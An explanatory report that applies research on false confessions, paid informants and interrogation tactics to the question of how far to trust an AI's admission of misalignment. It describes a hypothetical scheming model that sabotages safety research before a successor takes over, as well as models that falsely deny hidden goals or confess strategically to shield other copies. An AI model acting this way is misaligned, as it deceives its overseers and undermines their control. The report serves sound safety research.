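# False confessions, paid informants and lie detection as precedents for judging AI admissions

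## What an AI admission is and why human precedents are consulted

An AI admission is a statement by an artificial intelligence system about its actions or nature that counts against it. The matter may be small, such as an invented citation, but people who work on AI safety are most interested in a more serious admission, that the system has a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers did not intend and would not accept. Developers train a large model on data instead of specifying its goals directly, and they cannot yet reliably identify those goals by examining its internal workings. If a model ever says that it has been working against its developers, someone will have to decide whether to believe it.

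Police, courts and intelligence services make a similar decision whenever a person says something self-incriminating. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a 2025 review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, traces psychologists' interest in the problem back to 1908, when Hugo Münsterberg devoted a book chapter to "untrue confessions". That literature is the obvious place to look for guidance, provided its findings carry over to machines.

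In this report, a confession is an admission of guilt by a person or an AI, usually with an account of what was done and why. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* uses the word more narrowly, for a second output, separate from the model's answer, that training rewards only for honesty, so admitting that it rigged a test raises the model's score.

### The proposal to pay for an admission

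In *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and a co-author propose that developers offer a possibly misaligned AI something in return for revealing its misalignment. The paper comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group that uses "schemer" to mean a model that hides its misalignment and acts strategically against its developers.

The paper explains the idea with a story. In March 2028 a company has a model, CoCo-Q, that can do all of its software engineering. CoCo-Q would like to seize power but knows it is too weak, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research where nobody can easily check the work. The safety team cannot tell whether it is scheming. No major incident has occurred, and calls for a slowdown persuade nobody. In December the company deploys a successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and far more capable, and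 an AI takeover follows. According to the paper, a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented this.

Under such a deal, the developer donates to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In exchange, the model demonstrates how it is misaligned, stops its sabotage and reports the security holes it knows of. Most of the money stays in escrow until people with better tools can judge whether the model kept its side of the deal. An early schemer might accept because its alternatives are poor. The proposal is meant for a model that has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, expects better models to replace it and cannot count on them to share its goals. A model strong enough to take control would probably ignore the offer.

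Much of an admission's value lies in the information it provides. One commenter on the post thought that learning of the misalignment might account for a larger share of the benefits than the post's emphasis suggested, because discovering that a widely trusted AI had been looking for ways to take over could alarm people almost as much as catching it in the act. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, adds that researchers need concrete examples of hidden misbehaviour to train later models to be safe.

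However, a statement without evidence gives sceptics little reason to change their minds. Redwood Research lists several ways a model could come forward with nothing to trade. It may have done nothing wrong and say yes "for no particular reason". It may be broadly aligned but have a persona that thinks it unjust not to pay AIs. It may scheme in one context and merely chase its training score in another. Even a striking demonstration can have an innocent explanation. If the model supplies a string of characters that makes other copies of it misbehave, the string could be a prearranged signal for a revolt or a trick the model worked out to collect the fee.

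Another commenter therefore suggested paying the AI something for the admission and more for compelling evidence. The smaller payment gives a misaligned model that has no proof a reason to confess, but it also gives an aligned model a reason to confess falsely. *Making deals with AIs* describes a first trial of a bounty for self-reports in which the organisers paid for admissions as generic as a tendency to hallucinate. The larger payment is harder to collect falsely, but Transformer points out that a model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming might conclude that it can scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Redwood Research leans towards paying only models that are in fact scheming and can help, which postpones the decision about whether to believe an admission until someone can tell if it is true.

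The evidence a model could supply depends on what it admits. OpenAI argues that an admission of wrongdoing is easier to verify than the original task, since a model that hacked a test can show how it did so. This is a good argument for actions, but a goal the model has never acted on leaves no such trace, so the developer may have little besides the model's word. A true admission also does not prove that the model's accompanying claims are true. A reader of Redwood Research's blog worried that an early scheming model could lie about the threat from its successor to get better terms.

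### Four outcomes and what each mistake costs

A developer who asks a model about its goals can end up in any of four positions.

| Outcome | The AI is | The AI says it is | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True admission | misaligned | misaligned | The developer can hold the model back and study the flaw |
| False admission | aligned | misaligned | The developer pays for nothing, may shelve a sound model and may spend months on a flaw that does not exist |
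| True denial | aligned | aligned | No harm, but the developer cannot tell this from a false denial |
| False denial | misaligned | aligned | The developer deploys a model with a hidden goal |

Models have clear reasons to falsely deny being misaligned. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Transformer that a deal could be bad for the AI even if it goes roughly to plan, because revealing its misalignment invites its developers to modify it or keep it out of use. Researchers also routinely place models in invented situations to see what they do, and *Being honest with AIs* notes that a model offered a large payment for evidence of its misalignment might doubt that any of it is real.

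Criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as a worse error than acquitting a guilty one. Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. A developer might well rank the errors the other way, since shelving a sound model wastes money and time, while deploying a hidden schemer could, in the CoCo story, be catastrophic. An admission too weak to convict a person could then still justify holding a model back for a closer look. False admissions would still do harm, because people will stop acting on alarms if most of them turn out to be false.

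A false confession can also leave the real perpetrator free, because it closes the case. Kassin and colleagues cite a study of wrongful convictions in which DNA evidence identified 109 real perpetrators, 102 of whom had gone on to commit further crimes, 337 in all. Similarly, an AI model's admission of a minor or invented flaw could draw attention away from a serious one.

### How far an admission should move belief

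Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. In its odds form it reads:

odds of misalignment after the admission = odds before it × likelihood ratio

or, with M for "the model is misaligned" and A for "the model admits it":

P(M | A) / P(not M | A) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(A | M) / P(A | not M)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, how often misaligned models admit divided by how often aligned models do under the same questioning. P(M) is the base rate, the share of misaligned models in the group before anyone questions them. If the likelihood ratio is 1, an admission gives no information about whether the model is misaligned.

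In an invented example, 5% of models are misaligned, and 60% of misaligned models and 20% of aligned ones say they are misaligned when asked. Before a model is asked, the odds that it is misaligned are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 60% to 20%, or 3, so the odds after an admission are 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. Equivalently, among 1,000 models, 30 of the 50 misaligned ones and 190 of the 950 aligned ones make the admission, and 30 out of 220 is about 14%.

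Now suppose that the developer offers a reward, and the admission rates rise to 90% for misaligned models and 60% for aligned ones. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and the probability that a model that admits misalignment is misaligned drops to about 7%. The reward produces 15 more true admissions and 380 more false ones. It also makes denials more trustworthy, since the share of denying models that are misaligned falls from 2.6% (20 of 780) to 1.3% (5 of 385). So a reward that makes admissions weaker evidence of misalignment could still suit a developer who mainly wants to clear models for use.

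People tend to get this wrong by swapping two probabilities. They reason that because innocent people rarely confess, people who confess are rarely innocent. *Proposal to Reverse the View of a Confession*, a law article, illustrates the error with George Allen, who was convicted of rape and murder in 1983 although nothing but his confession connected him to the crime. The article concludes from a Bayesian calculation that a confession should only corroborate other solid evidence. Even on Blackstone's standard, the other evidence must by itself make guilt at least 51% likely. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of roughly ten for a confession, which would raise a 5% base rate to a probability of only about 34%.

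Because the base rate is so low, the result depends heavily on how often aligned models accuse themselves, and that rate differs between models. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B claimed traits that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two of Alibaba's Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of these admissions may have been true, because one of the traits was inventing citations, which an ordinary model may do anyway. Replacing 20% with 2.5% in the example without a reward still raises the probability after an admission from 14% to about 56%.

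The ratio can also fall below 1. Stewart (1996), in *The Interrogator's Fallacy*, sets out Robert Matthews's result that a confession raises the probability of guilt only if the innocent are less likely to confess than the guilty. Matthews had in mind terrorism trials, where a trained terrorist may withstand questioning that makes a suggestible innocent person confess. Similarly, a capable scheming model could be less likely to make an admission than agreeable, harmless models are, in which case an admission would be slight evidence that the model is harmless.

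De Macedo (2008), in *Guilt by Statistical Association*, objects that Matthews and Stewart overlook why the suspect is being interrogated. Suppose the probability of guilt is 75%, the police are nine times likelier to interrogate a guilty person than an innocent one, and 40% of the guilty but 60% of the innocent confess. The odds of guilt after a confession are then 3 × 9 × 2/3 = 18 to 1, or about 95%, so guilt looks more likely after the confession than before. But the increase comes entirely from the interrogation, which raises the odds to 27 to 1 before the confession lowers them to 18 to 1. Matthews's rule therefore still holds for the confession itself. De Macedo's point matters for setting the base rate, which is higher for a developer who questions only the models that a monitoring system has flagged than for one who questions them all.

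Stewart adds that evidence found through a confession, such as a body where the suspect said it would be, raises the probability of guilt, because an innocent person could hardly have supplied it. This is the strongest argument for the commenter's larger payment.

### The argument from precedent

Nobody knows the real admission rates for misaligned models, and so nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio. The human record comes in as a substitute, through an argument with two premises:

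1. Human confessions and rewarded testimony mislead under known conditions.
2. Those conditions hold when someone questions an AI.
3. Therefore AI admissions need a similar discount.

The first premise has strong support. Kassin and colleagues report that 13% of the more than 3,600 people in the US National Registry of Exonerations had confessed, as had 23% of those in homicide cases. False confessions by the accused or a codefendant played a part in nearly 30% of US cases that ended in DNA exoneration. These figures are shares of known wrongful convictions, and no one can calculate what proportion of all confessions are false.

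Researchers know about these cases because ground truth, meaning knowledge of what happened that did not depend on the confession, eventually emerged. In some cases the supposed victim was alive or the confessor could not have been there. In others the police caught the real culprit or a forensic test cleared the confessor. Comparable evidence may never emerge to expose a false admission about a model's goals.

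The second premise is much less secure, and each condition has to be tested separately. Some suspects confess so that they can sleep or go home, and a model needs neither. A promised reward, however, is central to the deal. Developers can also put the same question to the same model thousands of times with its memory reset, or inspect its internal states as it answers, which no detective can do with a suspect. Where a human condition is absent, the precedent gives no reason to discount a model's admission, but it gives no reason to trust it either, because a model may have its own causes of false admission. Transformer notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, partly blames misbehaviour by its models on the dystopian science fiction in their training data. A model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might conceivably confess falsely because it is imitating them.

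Kassin and Wrightsman's 1985 classification divides false confessions by cause. In a voluntary false confession, an innocent person confesses without pressure from a questioner. In a compliant one, the person knows the confession is false but gives it to escape pressure or gain a benefit. In an internalized one, the person has come to believe, at least for a time, that the confession is true. The distinction between compliant and internalized confessions makes sense for an AI only if the model has some view of itself that its words can match or contradict, and whether current models have one is disputed.

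## People who confess without being pressed, once or many times

Some people give false confessions voluntarily, without being interrogated. After the infant son of the aviator Charles Lindbergh was kidnapped in 1932, about 200 people came forward to confess. Other famous crimes have also drawn many false confessors, although nobody seems to have counted them carefully. For the "Black Dahlia" murder of 1947, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette gives about 50 and Time's *Telling Untruths* gives about 500. Publicity matters a great deal. A Pittsburgh prosecutor told the Post-Gazette that his city saw no such confessions because it had no cases "that people write books about".

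A volunteered confession can be weak evidence even when innocent people hardly ever confess, as the Lindbergh case shows. The United States had about 125 million inhabitants in 1932, so fewer than two innocent people in a million claimed the crime. If the real kidnapper had an even chance of coming forward, a confession was more than 300,000 times as likely from the kidnapper as from an innocent person (the likelihood ratio). Yet any one volunteer would have had only about one chance in 400 of being the kidnapper, because the whole country was under suspicion. A widely used AI model holds so many conversations that even a tiny rate of unprompted false admissions would produce a steady supply of them. But these all come from a single suspect, so their number means little until someone compares the rate with that of a model known to be sound.

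John Mark Karr's is the best-known recent voluntary confession. In August 2006, police in Thailand arrested Karr over the death of JonBenét Ramsey, a six-year-old killed in Boulder, Colorado, ten years earlier. He told the police and the Associated Press that he was responsible. According to Slate's *Why Make a False Confession?*, his ex-wife said he had been with her in Alabama at the time, and his brother said he had never spent any time in Boulder. According to Bustle's *Why Did John Mark Karr Confess to Killing JonBenet Ramsey?*, DNA from the girl's clothes then contradicted his story, and prosecutors never charged him.

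Barry (2006), in *Karr joins the ranks of crime star wanna-bes*, reports that the psychologist Saul Kassin was surprised that prosecutors did not automatically accept Karr's confession. Kassin credited technology with changing how police look at such cases. The prosecutors had a DNA profile that was independent of Karr's statements, and they dropped the case in less than two weeks.

### Why people volunteer

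Karr apparently wanted attention. Michael Welner, a forensic expert, told ABC News that Karr first sought acknowledgement by attaching himself to the girl's last moments and later wanted something more, perhaps fame. Karr had even chosen the film star who would play him. Welner also thought Karr had become more and more caught up in his fantasies, so he may have lost track of what was real.

Kassin and colleagues count a pathological desire for notoriety and an inability to tell fact from fantasy among the recognised reasons for confessing without being pressed. The inability comes from a breakdown in "reality monitoring", the ability to tell a memory of an event from something imagined. Others confess out of a need to punish themselves, which may be unconscious, and a criminologist interviewed by Time mentioned extreme guilt over a different crime. One innocent man confessed to a murder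 to impress his girlfriend, and another did so to mislead the police out of revenge.

Most people who volunteer a false confession probably never make the news, because the most common motive seems to be protecting the person who did it. Kassin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Malloy and others in which 17% of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police. Of these, 51.5%, or about 9% of all the detainees, said they had done so to protect someone else. In a 2010 study by Redlich and others, 53% of innocent people with mental illness gave the same reason.

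Both figures are self-reported. A detainee has some reason to describe a true confession as false, and taking the blame for a friend is a flattering explanation. Police may also have pressed some of those who were shielding a friend, so some of these confessions may not have been strictly voluntary. But people do sometimes take the blame for others. In field studies that Kassin and colleagues mention, several participants voluntarily accepted the blame for misconduct by another member of their group.

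### Henry Lee Lucas

Henry Lee Lucas claimed more than 600 killings, compared with Karr's one. Lucas was a drifter who had been to prison in Michigan for killing his mother. In June 1983, while in a Texas jail on a gun charge, he confessed to murdering his teenage companion, Becky Powell, and an elderly widow, Kate Rich. He later said that the sheriff had kept him naked in a freezing cell until he talked, according to *Dead Reckoning* (Rosenbaum, 1990), a Vanity Fair investigation. Under oath, the sheriff denied any impropriety. If Lucas was telling the truth, pressure produced his first confessions. It does not explain the hundreds that followed, because the first two would have been enough to get him out of the cell.

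Lucas then told a Texas Ranger, a state investigator, that he had killed at least a hundred more people. When the Ranger asked for details, Lucas wrote a list of 77 victims with childish sketches of their faces. Investigators soon found that one abduction and murder he described had never happened, and nobody ever linked any of the 77 to a real body. But the local sheriff had already told the press that Lucas had killed hundreds.

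Lucas's story became easier to believe when detectives from around the country began bringing him their own unsolved cases, because he no longer had to invent victims. They often showed him photographs first, which helped him get details right. In the Los Angeles Times article *Reputed Mass Killer Now Says He Slew Only One*, Ranger Bob Prince, who helped run the operation, flatly denied that officers had fed Lucas information to clear cases.

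Sheriff Jim Boutwell of Williamson County took Lucas into his jail at Georgetown, where he and the Rangers ran a Henry Lee Lucas Homicide Task Force with special state funding. The Rangers scheduled detectives' visits two or three months ahead and organised "Lucas seminars" to share their expertise on serial killers. By Lucas's account, five or six officers came to see him every day. The number of killings he claimed rose from 77 to 156 in a conversation with Boutwell and later passed 600. Police forces cleared more than 200 killings based on his confessions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Mass Killer' a Fraud, Texas Official Says* (1986).

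Before his arrest Lucas had been living in a converted chicken coop. At Georgetown he had a carpeted cell and a colour television with cable, and the Dallas Observer's *Dead Wrong* also lists art lessons, home-cooked meals and midnight milk shakes on demand. Rosenbaum writes that Lucas got a strawberry milk shake for each new murder he agreed to confess to. He also had a strong reason to keep confessing. He had already been sentenced to death after confessing to the killing of an unidentified woman whom police called Orange Socks, and Prince told a trade paper that Lucas would go to death row once he had no more information or no longer wanted to talk. Another confession therefore did him almost no further harm and postponed the move to death row.

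Lucas named a friend, Ottis Toole, as his accomplice, and Toole cheerfully confirmed everything, including the claim that he had barbecued some of the victims. Detectives treated this as corroboration, but it added little, because Toole would have agreed whatever Lucas said. He was in a Florida jail facing a death sentence of his own, was devoted to Lucas and, as he later told Rosenbaum, felt that he had nothing to lose.

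Ordinary records contradicted the confessions. In Waco, where Lucas had confessed to three murders, deputy sheriff Truman Simons compared the dates of Lucas's traffic tickets with those of the killings. Vic Feazell, the Waco district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that Lucas could not have committed about 30 of the murders on the Rangers' list because he had been in another part of the country (*Killer's Case a True Trial for Texas D.A*, 1991). Blood banks in Houston and New Orleans had records of Lucas selling his blood for seven to ten dollars a pint during a period when he was supposedly robbing and killing two or three people a week.

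Lucas claimed to have killed Deborah Sue Williamson in Lubbock, Texas, in 1975, and her parents, Bob and Joyce Lemons, did much of the checking themselves. Lucas said he killed her inside the house, but the murder had happened outside, and he described both the house and Williamson wrongly. Her parents eventually sold their home to pay for an investigation. They found that he had been in jail in Maryland or at work in Pennsylvania at the time of some of his supposed murders in Texas or California. Lucas had named Toole as his accomplice in the Lubbock murder, but by most accounts the two men did not meet until 1979.

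Lucas recanted before a grand jury in Waco in 1985, and the task force soon disbanded. A year later the Texas attorney general, Jim Mattox, published a report that compared Lucas's movements with his confessions. Vic Feazell's *The Lucas Database*, a searchable archive built from the report, describes how a timeline based on work records, sales receipts and witness interviews ruled out dozens of the claimed murders. Mattox called the confessions a "grand fraud". He said Lucas had never led the police to a body they had not already found, and that no physical evidence tied him to any murder except those of his mother, Rich and Powell.

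### Sture Bergwall

Sture Bergwall, a psychiatric hospital patient who called himself Thomas Quick, became known as Sweden's most notorious serial killer after he confessed to unsolved murders. He already had a record of petty crime, sexual offences and drug abuse. He eventually claimed 39 murders, according to The Justice Gap's *Thomas Quick*. ABA Journal's *Swedish 'serial killer' who falsely confessed is freed* reports that Swedish courts convicted him of eight between 1994 and 2001, without forensic evidence or eyewitnesses.

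According to The Local, an English-language news site, Bergwall said he remembered the murders after treatment at Säter hospital, where he was taking large amounts of benzodiazepines, a class of sedative. By his own account, he became addicted to them and realised that he would get more if he confessed to further atrocities during therapy sessions. In *Mysteriet falske tilståelser* (2016), a feature in the Norwegian psychology journal Psykologtidsskriftet, the legal scholar Ulf Stridbeck said that Bergwall's circumstances improved once he began to confess and that he had hoped for rewards. Bergwall later said that he had wanted attention and drugs.

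The belief in repressed memories, fashionable in the 1990s, let investigators excuse a poor account of a murder. London Review of Books' *The Thomas Quick Affair* notes that a repressed memory could hardly be expected to emerge all at once, so a fragmented confession fitted the theory. The murders Bergwall confessed to varied far more in place, method and type of victim than a serial killer's usually do. When a dog found what looked like a splinter of bone at one of the supposed murder sites, two scientific experts were quite sure that it came from a girl of about the right age, and one prosecution relied on it as the clinching evidence. Molecular analysis later identified it as fibreboard.

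Bergwall stopped cooperating with the police in 2001. In 2008 the documentary maker Hannes Råstam visited him and worked through 50,000 pages of court documents, therapy notes and interrogations. Råstam concluded that no technical evidence supported any of the convictions, according to a press feature on News Sniffer. Bergwall withdrew his confessions, and courts ordered retrials. Prosecutors then conceded that they did not have enough evidence to try him again without the confessions. The last of the eight cases collapsed in July 2013, and he left the hospital after more than 20 years.

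A Swedish government commission then asked how this had happened. *Yttrande med anledning av Bergwallkommissionens rapport*, Lagercrantz AB's response on behalf of the parents of one supposed victim, lists the commission's explanations. They include Bergwall's own statements, high doses of benzodiazepines that may have made him more inclined to invent things, and the special consideration officials showed him, above all during the police investigation. The drugs make his motives hard to classify. He may have lied for a reward in some sessions and half believed his stories in others.

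### How both sides came to depend on the confessions

Lucas and Bergwall were both rewarded when someone accepted a confession, whether or not it was true. The institutions around them benefited either way too, because a detective could close a file, a prosecutor could win a conviction and a therapist could see a theory confirmed. The rewards and the confessions continued, in part because each accepted confession made the next easier to accept. A man believed to have killed dozens of people was a natural suspect for another murder.

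Those who benefited from these confessions stood to lose if anyone checked them. Lucas could have lost his cell at Georgetown, and Bergwall his supply of drugs. The police would have had to reopen their cases and admit a public mistake, which the local sheriff had made harder by going to the press before anyone had tested the claims. The London Review of Books concludes that the Quick verdicts "suited everyone involved" apart from the victims' relatives and anyone the real murderers might go on to kill. In Texas, even the relatives often preferred not to know. When Joyce Lemons asked other families to press for the truth, they told her that it was over and would not bring their child back.

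People who did express doubts met resistance. The Lubbock detectives were furious with the Lemonses, and the task force refused to consider what they had found. In 1986, after Feazell had helped to expose the hoax, federal prosecutors charged him with taking bribes. He argued that the case was retaliation, but the head of the state police denied having Feazell investigated because of Lucas. A jury acquitted Feazell of every charge.

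A false confession can also keep police from finding the evidence against it. Simons believed he had been close to getting a confession from another suspect in the Waco killings, but the man stopped talking as soon as Lucas claimed them. Colonel Jim Adams, the head of the state police, defended the Rangers in 1986 by saying that he knew of no case attributed to Lucas in which anyone else had later been charged. That is weak evidence, because police seldom look for a second culprit in a case they have closed. In at least one case, investigators did eventually find one. A court had convicted Lucas of the 1983 murder of Laura Purchase, a Houston woman. DNA analysis ruled him out in 2008, and in 2021 investigators arrested another man whose DNA matched, as Law&Crime's *DNA Leads to 1983 Murder Suspect After Authorities Debunk Previous Admission* (2021) reports. The man died after his arrest,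 according to ABC13.

By the end, Lucas's confessions were almost worthless as evidence of his guilt. When detectives first showed him a picture of Deborah Sue Williamson, he said that he had never seen her. A year later he confessed to killing her. Someone who confesses to nearly every case put to him is about as likely to confess when innocent as when guilty, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Lucas also claimed to have killed the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, to have delivered the poison for the mass deaths at Jonestown in Guyana and to have "done about a thousand in Canada". These claims did not prompt the task force to re-examine his more ordinary confessions. Detectives can test whether a suspect will confess to anything by asking about a murder that never took place.

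Nearly everyone who stopped the confessions came from outside the arrangement. The Lemonses wanted to find the person who had killed their daughter, Feazell had a rival suspect to convict, and the journalists would have a story if they proved a famous killer innocent. They had interests too, but theirs gave them a reason to look at records that had been available all along. Years after the Texas report, police in Utah were still treating murders as solved by Lucas's confessions, and two officials there told Deseret News for *Did serial killer lie about 600 slayings?* that they had never heard of the report.

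### Which motives a language model could share

Several of these motives depend on feelings that nobody has shown a language model to have. Confessing for fame requires caring about being known, and confessing as self-punishment requires guilt, or at least a belief that one deserves to suffer. A model may apologise at length because its training favoured contrite answers, but this isn't evidence that it feels a need to be punished. False confessions made for fame or self-punishment therefore give little reason to distrust an AI admission.

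Confusing fact with fantasy has a much closer counterpart in language models. A model learns to continue text plausibly, and later training makes it more accurate but doesn't guarantee that a fluent account of its own past or motives is based on any record of them. If a researcher asks a model to reveal the secret goals it has been hiding from its creators, the expected next line is a confession, and the model could produce one without wanting anything. Lucas similarly gave detectives the killer's story they had come to hear, although he knew what he was doing. A reply to a neutral question about the same subject would be less open to this doubt.

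A model could conceivably also take the blame to protect other models, though it would not need to love them as a parent loves the child whose crime they claim. If it shared goals with other copies of itself, it might falsely say that a fault was its alone in order to end an investigation that would otherwise reach them. Only a model that was already misaligned would have much reason to make such a strategic false admission, so the admission would be wrong in its details but would correctly indicate that something was amiss.

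Reward is the motive that applies most directly to AI models, because it can change what a model says even if the model wants nothing in the way Lucas wanted milk shakes. During training, a developer adjusts a model so that it gives more of the answers that score well. If the graders give high marks to striking admissions and cannot tell which are true, training will produce more striking admissions. OpenAI's confession method avoids this only to the extent that its graders can recognise honesty. A cash offer made to a model after training, by contrast, can work only if the model understands the offer and acts on it.

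An institution that wanted evidence of misalignment could then repeat the Georgetown arrangement without anyone being dishonest. A research team that extracts a dramatic admission gets a publication, press coverage and perhaps funding for more such work. It may try many prompts and report the one that succeeded. If transcripts of the admission spread online and enter the training data, later models will have an example to imitate, and their admissions will appear to confirm the original finding. A second model that backs up the first one's story deserves the caution that detectives should have applied to Toole, especially if both models learned from the same text.

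Nobody has shown that this is happening, and commercial pressure pushes strongly the other way. The Texas police wanted confessions, but a company selling a model would usually prefer a denial. That could create a similar arrangement around reassuring answers, in which the company deploys the model that denies having hidden goals and has little reason to test the denial. An AI laboratory might have both incentives, with a safety team that benefits from finding misalignment and a product team that benefits from its absence. Their disagreement could be useful if each can examine the other's evidence.

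Redwood Research's proposal to hold most of a model's payment in escrow removes part of the problem, because an unverified admission earns little. It does not change the rewards for the people who obtain the admission. Texas had the traffic tickets all along, and a developer may likewise have logs of what a model did, but someone has to want to check them. That job is best given to people whose funding and reputation do not depend on whether the admission is true.

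## Confessions given to escape pressure or gain leniency

Unlike Lucas and Bergwall, most suspects begin by denying the crime, and the police have to persuade them to confess. An innocent suspect who gives in while still knowing they are innocent makes a compliant false confession. American police once beat suspects to get confessions, but shifted towards psychological methods after the Supreme Court overturned three convictions based on such confessions in 1936. The most influential of these methods is the Reid technique, which John E. Reid developed with Fred Inbau in the 1940s. According to Kassin and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of investigators and an estimated two-thirds of police executives in the United States have trained in it.

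### The Reid technique

The investigator begins with a "Behavior Analysis Interview" to decide whether the suspect is lying, asking 15 to 20 questions that supposedly provoke telling reactions. Refusing to guess who committed the crime, slouching and looking away all count as signs of guilt. These signs are unreliable. Untrained people correctly tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and training makes no significant difference. The investigator can therefore mistake innocent people for liars and interrogate them on the presumption that they are guilty.

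That presumption affects how investigators question suspects. In a 2003 experiment by Kassin and others, mock interrogators who expected guilt asked more incriminating questions and pressed harder for a confession. The suspects then sounded defensive, and people who listened to recordings of the interrogations judged them guilty even when they were innocent.

The interrogation takes place in a small, bare room, with the suspect cut off from family and friends. The investigator first states as a certainty that the suspect committed the crime. When the suspect tries to deny it, the investigator interrupts, counters objections and rejects alibis.

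The investigator may then use a false-evidence ploy, claiming to have evidence that does not exist. A 1969 Supreme Court ruling allows American police to do this. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents lying in pools of blood. After several hours of accusations, a detective told him that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker. In fact, his father was still in a coma and soon died. Tankleff confessed, and it took 18 years to clear his name. England, Germany, Japan and several other countries ban the ploy, and ten US states had banned it for minors by the time Kassin and colleagues published their review.

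Meanwhile, the investigator makes the crime seem excusable, a tactic psychologists call minimization. For example, the investigator might tell someone suspected of stealing from an employer that the company is to blame for paying so little. American courts usually exclude a confession that police obtained with an explicit promise of leniency. Minimization contains no such promise, but suspects infer one anyway. In a 1991 study, Kassin and McNall gave people one of three versions of a murder interrogation. Those who read a version in which the detective blamed the victim expected a lighter sentence than those who read a neutral version, as if the detective had promised one. The Reid manual attributes this inference to suspects' "wishful thinking", but that can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the study weren't facing a sentence themselves.

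Finally, the investigator asks the suspect to choose between two accounts that both imply guilt, with a question such as "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?" Once the suspect accepts the milder account, the investigator works to turn it into a full confession.

### Why an innocent person might agree

A suspect under this kind of pressure compares immediate relief with a punishment that is distant and uncertain. Put simply, the suspect confesses if

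R > d × (C − D)

where R is the value of the relief that comes from confessing now, C is the punishment the suspect expects after confessing, and D is the punishment expected after continuing to deny it. The remaining term, d, is the weight the suspect gives to the future, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the present).

The relief can be sleep, a phone call, a drug or permission to go home, and it becomes more valuable as the hours pass. Most interrogations last between 30 minutes and two hours, but those that led to proven false confessions lasted an average of 16.3 hours in cases where the length is known. This may be partly because police spend longer on serious crimes, but exhaustion also seems to matter. In an experiment in which students were falsely accused of crashing a computer, the odds of confessing were 4.5 times higher among those who felt very sleepy. Lack of sleep also makes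 it harder to think about consequences, which lowers d.

Minimization makes confessing seem less harmful to the suspect. The false-evidence ploy makes denial seem worse, because denying the crime seems pointless if the police can prove it anyway. The ploy is so dangerous for innocent people because they would normally have more reason than the guilty to expect a denial to succeed, and the ploy takes that reason away.

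Innocent people may also underestimate C because they trust the truth to come out. When Kassin and Norwick accused volunteers of a mock crime, 81% of the innocent waived their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of the guilty. Many of the innocent explained they had nothing to hide. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison before DNA cleared him, said of his confession, "I thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end."

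Even a threat to examine real evidence can therefore lead to false confessions. In experiments by Perillo and Kassin, innocent students were more likely to confess to cheating if the experimenter said that a camera had recorded the session and someone would check the tape later. They could sign to end the unpleasantness and count on the tape to clear them. But the effect is uncertain. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment in which a similar bluff made no difference.

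Several of these pressures were present in the Central Park jogger case. In 1989, five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed within 72 hours to the rape and beating of a woman in New York, four of them on videotape (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005). Each boy expected to go home after confessing, and each played down his own part while putting the others at the centre of the attack. They retracted their confessions immediately, but juries convicted them. Years later a serial rapist, Matias Reyes, confessed that he had acted alone, and DNA from the scene confirmed his guilt. The courts cleared the five in 2002.

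Cases with several suspects carry an extra risk. When police tell an innocent suspect that a companion has named him as the main offender, he may admit to a smaller role because he thinks nobody will believe a complete denial. *False Confessions*, a 2024 review by Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski, calls this a "leverage" false confession and points out that police can obtain one without misconduct.

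### The cheating experiment

Case files can't show how much a tactic changes the value of a confession, because nobody knows how many guilty and innocent suspects faced it without confessing. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) solved this problem by running an experiment in which they controlled which suspects were guilty.

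Researchers recruited 330 students for what was supposedly a study of decision making. Each student was paired with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers, and the two had to solve some logic problems together and others alone. In the guilty condition, the partner asked for help with a problem the student was supposed to solve alone, and most students gave it. In the innocent condition, the partner did not ask.

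An experimenter who did not know which students were guilty then told each one that the pair had given the same wrong answer. He said the professor was upset and might treat the matter as cheating, and asked the student to sign a confession. He made minimizing remarks to some students, such as "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was." He offered some a deal in which they could settle the matter by signing and returning for another session without credit. If they refused, the professor would come and handle it as he saw fit. Other students got both tactics or neither.

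The first two columns of figures below are the confession rates that Russano and colleagues found, and the likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. The last two columns come from applying Bayes' rule to a group in which 5% are guilty.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Likelihood ratio | Chance of guilt after a confession | Chance of guilt after a denial |
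|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 29% | 2.9% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 21% | 1.7% |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 19% | 1.2% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 10% | 1.2% |

Each tactic produced more true confessions but made a confession weaker evidence of guilt. Adding a deal to minimization was particularly unhelpful because it raised true confessions by only 6 percentage points and false ones by 25, without making denials any more trustworthy.

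A tactic can do this damage without affecting innocent people more strongly than guilty ones. Russano and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how the two groups responded to the tactics. Suppose a tactic multiplies everyone's odds of confessing by five. The confession rate rises from 46% to about 81% among the guilty and from 6% to about 24% among the innocent. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from nearly 8 to about 3, because the guilty rate can only slightly more than double before reaching 100%, while the innocent rate can increase many times over.

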